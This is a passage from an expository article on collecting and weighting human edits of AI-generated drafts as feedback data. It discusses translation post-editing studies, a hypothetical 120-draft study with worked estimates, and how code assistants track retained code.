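Collecting reasons takes longer. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, people spent another 275 to 308 seconds per item explaining their judgments aloud, about five times as long as the judgments themselves took. A more structured method added much less time in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), where annotators marked the parts of two answers that they liked or disliked. This took 455 seconds per pair, compared with 419 for choosing the better answer. Both tasks required reading two long answers, so the extra 36 seconds would matter more for a one-word correction. Showing a short menu of reasons for a random sample of changes would limit the added time.

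People's accounts of their own editing can also be wrong. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), half of the software developers surveyed said AI tools hadn't changed how often they edited their code. Yet in usage logs, the number of deletions rose by about 102 a month among AI users and by 7.6 among non-users. Researchers can check editors' stated reasons by looking at changes to passages that had no errors. An editor who often gives "error" as the reason for these changes is probably mislabeling some matters of taste.

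When several editors work on the same draft, the developer should keep every version. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset of judgments about chatbot answers, collected three to five judgments per item and kept the three that agreed most. This reduces noise, but filtering edits this way would remove individual tastes and sometimes the work of the only editor who noticed a fault.

A developer could assign drafts fairly by copying the design of *DivEMT*, a 2022 study by Sarti and colleagues. In each language, one translator translated a document from scratch, and two others each edited a different system's draft of it. The translators swapped roles from one document to the next, which kept differences in translators' speed and documents' difficulty from favoring one condition. They also practiced on five documents that the researchers left out of the analysis. Editors could alternate between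 two sets of instructions in the same way.

### Steering editors with highlights

QE4PE (quality estimation for post-editing), the 2025 study with planted errors, combined several of these steps. Sarti and colleagues studied 42 translators to find out whether highlighting suspected errors helps professionals.

Three translators per language first edited the drafts without highlights. The researchers used these edits to create "consensus" highlights, which marked wording as a minor error if two of the three translators had changed it and as a major error if all three had. A second set of highlights came from a model trained to detect translation errors, and a third from the translation system's own uncertainty.

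Another 24 translators, 12 for Italian and 12 for Dutch, then did a short practice task so that the researchers could group them by speed and, within each group, randomly assign them to one of the three kinds of highlight or to none. All 24 edited the same 325 segments, then a few more documents without highlights. Finally, six other translators per language marked the errors in 148 of the drafts and in every edited version.

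Sarti and colleagues checked how the translators without highlights had treated the same wording, to see whether the highlights changed what people edited. The table shows the results for the consensus highlights. The second row comes from ratios in the paper.

| Share of characters edited | Italian: no highlights | Italian: highlights | Dutch: no highlights | Dutch: highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
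| In the wording selected for highlighting | 18% | 37% | 28% | 26% |
| In the rest of the text | 3% | 8% | 11% | 6% |

Translators who saw no highlights were still more likely to edit the wording highlighted for others than the rest of the text, so the highlights often pointed to real problems. But their effect differed between languages. With highlights, translators into Italian edited more of both the highlighted wording and the rest of the text. Translators into Dutch edited the highlighted wording about as much as those without highlights did, but edited the rest only about half as much. They may have assumed that text without a highlight was fine.

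None of the highlights made translators consistently faster. On biomedical texts, two thirds of the translators who had used highlights were up to twice as slow with them as they later were without them. On social media posts, two thirds were up to three times as fast with them. Sarti and colleagues suggest that translators took longer to check highlighted medical terms, while style problems in the posts were quick to fix. However, the biomedical comparison relies on only 257 words of later text.

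The effect on quality was just as mixed. The next table shows the average number of errors per translator in the 148 segments.

| Version | Italian: major | Italian: minor | Dutch: major | Dutch: minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine draft | 55 | 95 | 39 | 95 |
| Edited without highlights | 19 | 79 | 24 | 77 |
| Edited with consensus highlights | 6 | 38 | 32 | 88 |
| Edited with highlights from the system's uncertainty | 42 | 77 | 18 | 66 |
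| Edited with highlights from the trained model | 28 | 71 | 30 | 104 |

Consensus highlights gave the best result in Italian, but in Dutch translators left more errors with them than with no highlights. Each average covers only three translators. All three kinds of highlight helped with the planted errors, yet most translators said the highlights hadn't influenced their editing or helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed.

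Highlights would therefore give a preference dataset corrections of faults that editors might have overlooked, but they could also make an unchanged passage without a highlight weaker evidence of approval. A developer can measure both effects by randomly withholding the highlights from some editors.

### A study with 120 drafts

Suppose a developer wants to know how far to trust people's edits to a model's business letters, and runs a study using 120 drafts of ten passages each. In each draft, the model wrote eight passages, a person wrote one sound passage, and the remaining passage contains a planted error. Two people checked the sound passages beforehand.

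Twelve editors receive 40 drafts each, and four editors work on each draft. Two of the four have a strict brief to correct only errors, and the other two may change anything. Each editor uses the strict brief for half of their drafts. At a minute per passage, the editing takes 80 hours.

The editors make 480 decisions about each kind of control passage and 3,840 about the model's passages. Here are some invented results:

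| Share of passages changed | Strict brief | Free brief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound passages | 4% | 16% | 10% |
| Passages with a planted error | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| The model's passages | 18% | 26% | 22% |

The developer can now estimate how many of the model's passages were faulty. Let $f$ be the share of sound passages that editors change, $d$ the share of faulty ones, and $c$ the share of the model's passages. If a proportion $p$ of the model's passages is faulty, then $c = pd + (1-p)f$, so

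$$p = \frac{c - f}{d - f} = \frac{0.22 - 0.10}{0.50 - 0.10} = 0.30$$

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The earlier example of 1,000 passages assumed this 30%, but the control passages provide an estimate of it. The margin of error is about 7 percentage points if every decision is independent, but it is wider in practice because the same editors and passages recur.

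The two briefs help separate repairs from changes made for taste. In these results, a change to one of the model's passages has an 84% chance of marking a fault under the strict brief, but only 57% under the free brief. The developer could give strict-brief edits more weight in a model for everyone and look for personal tastes in the extra changes editors make under the free brief.

Comparing the four editors provides more information. The next table uses the average rates for both briefs and assumes that editors notice faults independently.

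| Editors who changed the passage | Expected number of the model's passages | Chance that the draft was faulty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 459 | 4% |
| One | 268 | 27% |
| Two | 141 | 77% |
| Three | 74 | 97% |
| Four | 18 | Over 99% |

These passages yield 845 edit pairs, and the draft was faulty in 68% of them. If the developer drops the pairs from passages that only one editor changed, 577 remain and the share rises to 87%, but this also discards 72 of the 576 pairs with faulty drafts. It is better to keep the single-editor pairs and multiply their training loss by 0.27. If the same editor makes the same kind of change in other letters, the developer can use those pairs at full weight in a model personalized for that editor.

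Fine-tuning data needs a different filter. When three editors changed a passage and the fourth left it alone, the unchanged version has a 97% chance of being faulty, so it is a poor text to imitate. Passages that no editor changed are much safer to imitate.

The planted errors also test the assumption of independence. If it holds, all four editors should miss the same error in only seven or eight of the 120 cases. If that happens in 30 cases, some faults are hard for everyone to spot, and the chance that a passage nobody changed is faulty rises from 4% to 14%. The study is too small to rank individual editors, because each sees 40 planted errors and each editor's margin of error is about 15 percentage points. It could still identify someone who misses nearly all of them.

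Finally, other people compare three versions of each of 200 changed passages, shown in random order: the draft, one editor's version, and a version by someone who never saw the draft. If they prefer the edit to the draft in 75% of cases, the margin of error is about 6 points. If they usually prefer the version written without the draft to both others, the edits are poor targets for fine-tuning.

### What do code assistants record?

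Companies that make code assistants already track what happens to a suggestion after a user accepts it. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, focusing on acceptance rate could favor many short, simple suggestions. GitHub therefore also counts accepted and retained characters, and reports that a new model increased them by 20%. In *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), Microsoft's teams measure how many accepted characters users keep after 30 seconds and five minutes.

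The same report shows how much an interface can affect feedback. In a randomized experiment, Microsoft kept the model fixed but stopped suggestions from reappearing after users had ignored them. The number of suggestions that users dismissed fell by 22.4%. A developer who changed the interface and the model together could easily have credited the model for the drop.

Five minutes may be too short to learn whether code is useful. In *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026) tracked AI-generated code for much longer after 1,141 developers accepted it. An editor extension saved the file whenever a developer paused for a second, producing 53,614 pairs of code before and after an edit. The developers abandoned 31% of the suggestions within 15 minutes, and the number of edits dropped steeply only after that. They usually kept a suggestion nearly intact or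 deleted it completely. The suggestions came from models of 2024 and early 2025, so people may keep more of what current models write.

Deleting suggested code is strong evidence that it wasn't useful, but doesn't show what the programmer wanted instead. An early edit may not show that either. Liang and colleagues gave language models a suggestion and the programmer's first edit, and asked them to predict the final code. On 15 specially written problems, 71% of the frontier models' errors came from undoing the programmer's edit.

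Direct rewriting is even rarer with agents, which write and run code over many steps. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) analyzed almost 18,000 sessions and found that 59.4% of the code agents wrote ended up in the version users saved to their projects. Users deleted 29.8% and rewrote less than 3%. The agents overwrote the rest, typically after a user had objected. Users responded to about 46% of agents' turns with a correction, a rejection or a report that something had failed. A dataset with only typed edits would miss most of this feedback.

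Code that survives isn't necessarily good. In sessions where the agent wrote nearly everything, 65.0% of its code survived, compared with 55.9% when people and agents wrote the code together. Baumann and colleagues warn that users may have checked the mostly agent-written code less. A security scanner also found more new vulnerabilities in that code, 0.47 per 1,000 lines compared with 0.15 in the jointly written code. The two kinds of session may have involved different tasks, so these figures don't prove that less checking caused the difference.

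### Limits of the procedure

Time logs don't show what a person was doing during a pause, so researchers have to choose a cutoff. *PERSONAJUDGE* removed pauses longer than 30 seconds, while Sarti and colleagues removed only those longer than five minutes and found that this choice didn't affect their results. A short cutoff can remove the time an editor spends looking up a term, and a long one can count a phone call as thinking. In the data from Liang and colleagues, one sequence of edits lasted 283 days, which doesn't measure effort. Developers should check whether their conclusions hold with several cutoffs.

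Keystroke logs raise privacy problems because they can contain text that the person typed and then deleted. Liang and colleagues used two programs to remove personal information, and Baumann and colleagues also removed passwords and access keys. Both datasets include only people who agreed to share their work, and Baumann and colleagues describe their participants as early adopters. A company could reduce the risk by storing only the number and timing of keystrokes, but then it couldn't see which alternatives an editor had tried.

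People who know researchers are recording them may edit more carefully than usual. Random assignment makes comparisons within a study fair but doesn't remove this effect. Hiding control passages with planted errors in ordinary work would help, but errors that editors missed could reach customers. The company would have to tell editors that tests occur and remove every planted error before using the text.

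The results also depend on the choice of controls. In QE4PE, translators without highlights always fixed some planted errors and never fixed others, so a different selection could have produced a very different rate of missed errors. Faults that experts have found in the model's earlier drafts would be more realistic than invented ones. Human passages also need to be checked for errors. The professional translations in Fischer and Läubli's study contained wrong terms and omissions, and counting corrections of those as needless edits would exaggerate how often editors change sound text.

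The labor required limits how widely a developer can use the full procedure. The study of 120 letters needs 80 hours of editing, plus the time to write the fresh versions and compare them. A developer could run the procedure on a small sample and apply the estimates to a larger collection of ordinary edits if the drafts, editors and instructions are similar. A new model would make new kinds of errors, so the developer would have to repeat the study.

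Long and technical drafts are the hardest to study, because few people can tell which passages are correct. In Minder and colleagues' study, translators left more errors in research abstracts than experts in the field did, and adding translators wouldn't have supplied the missing knowledge. Tests and security scanners can find some coding faults that users overlook. A legal opinion or a medical summary has no comparable automatic check, so the developer would have to pay specialists to identify the correct passages before testing anyone else on them.
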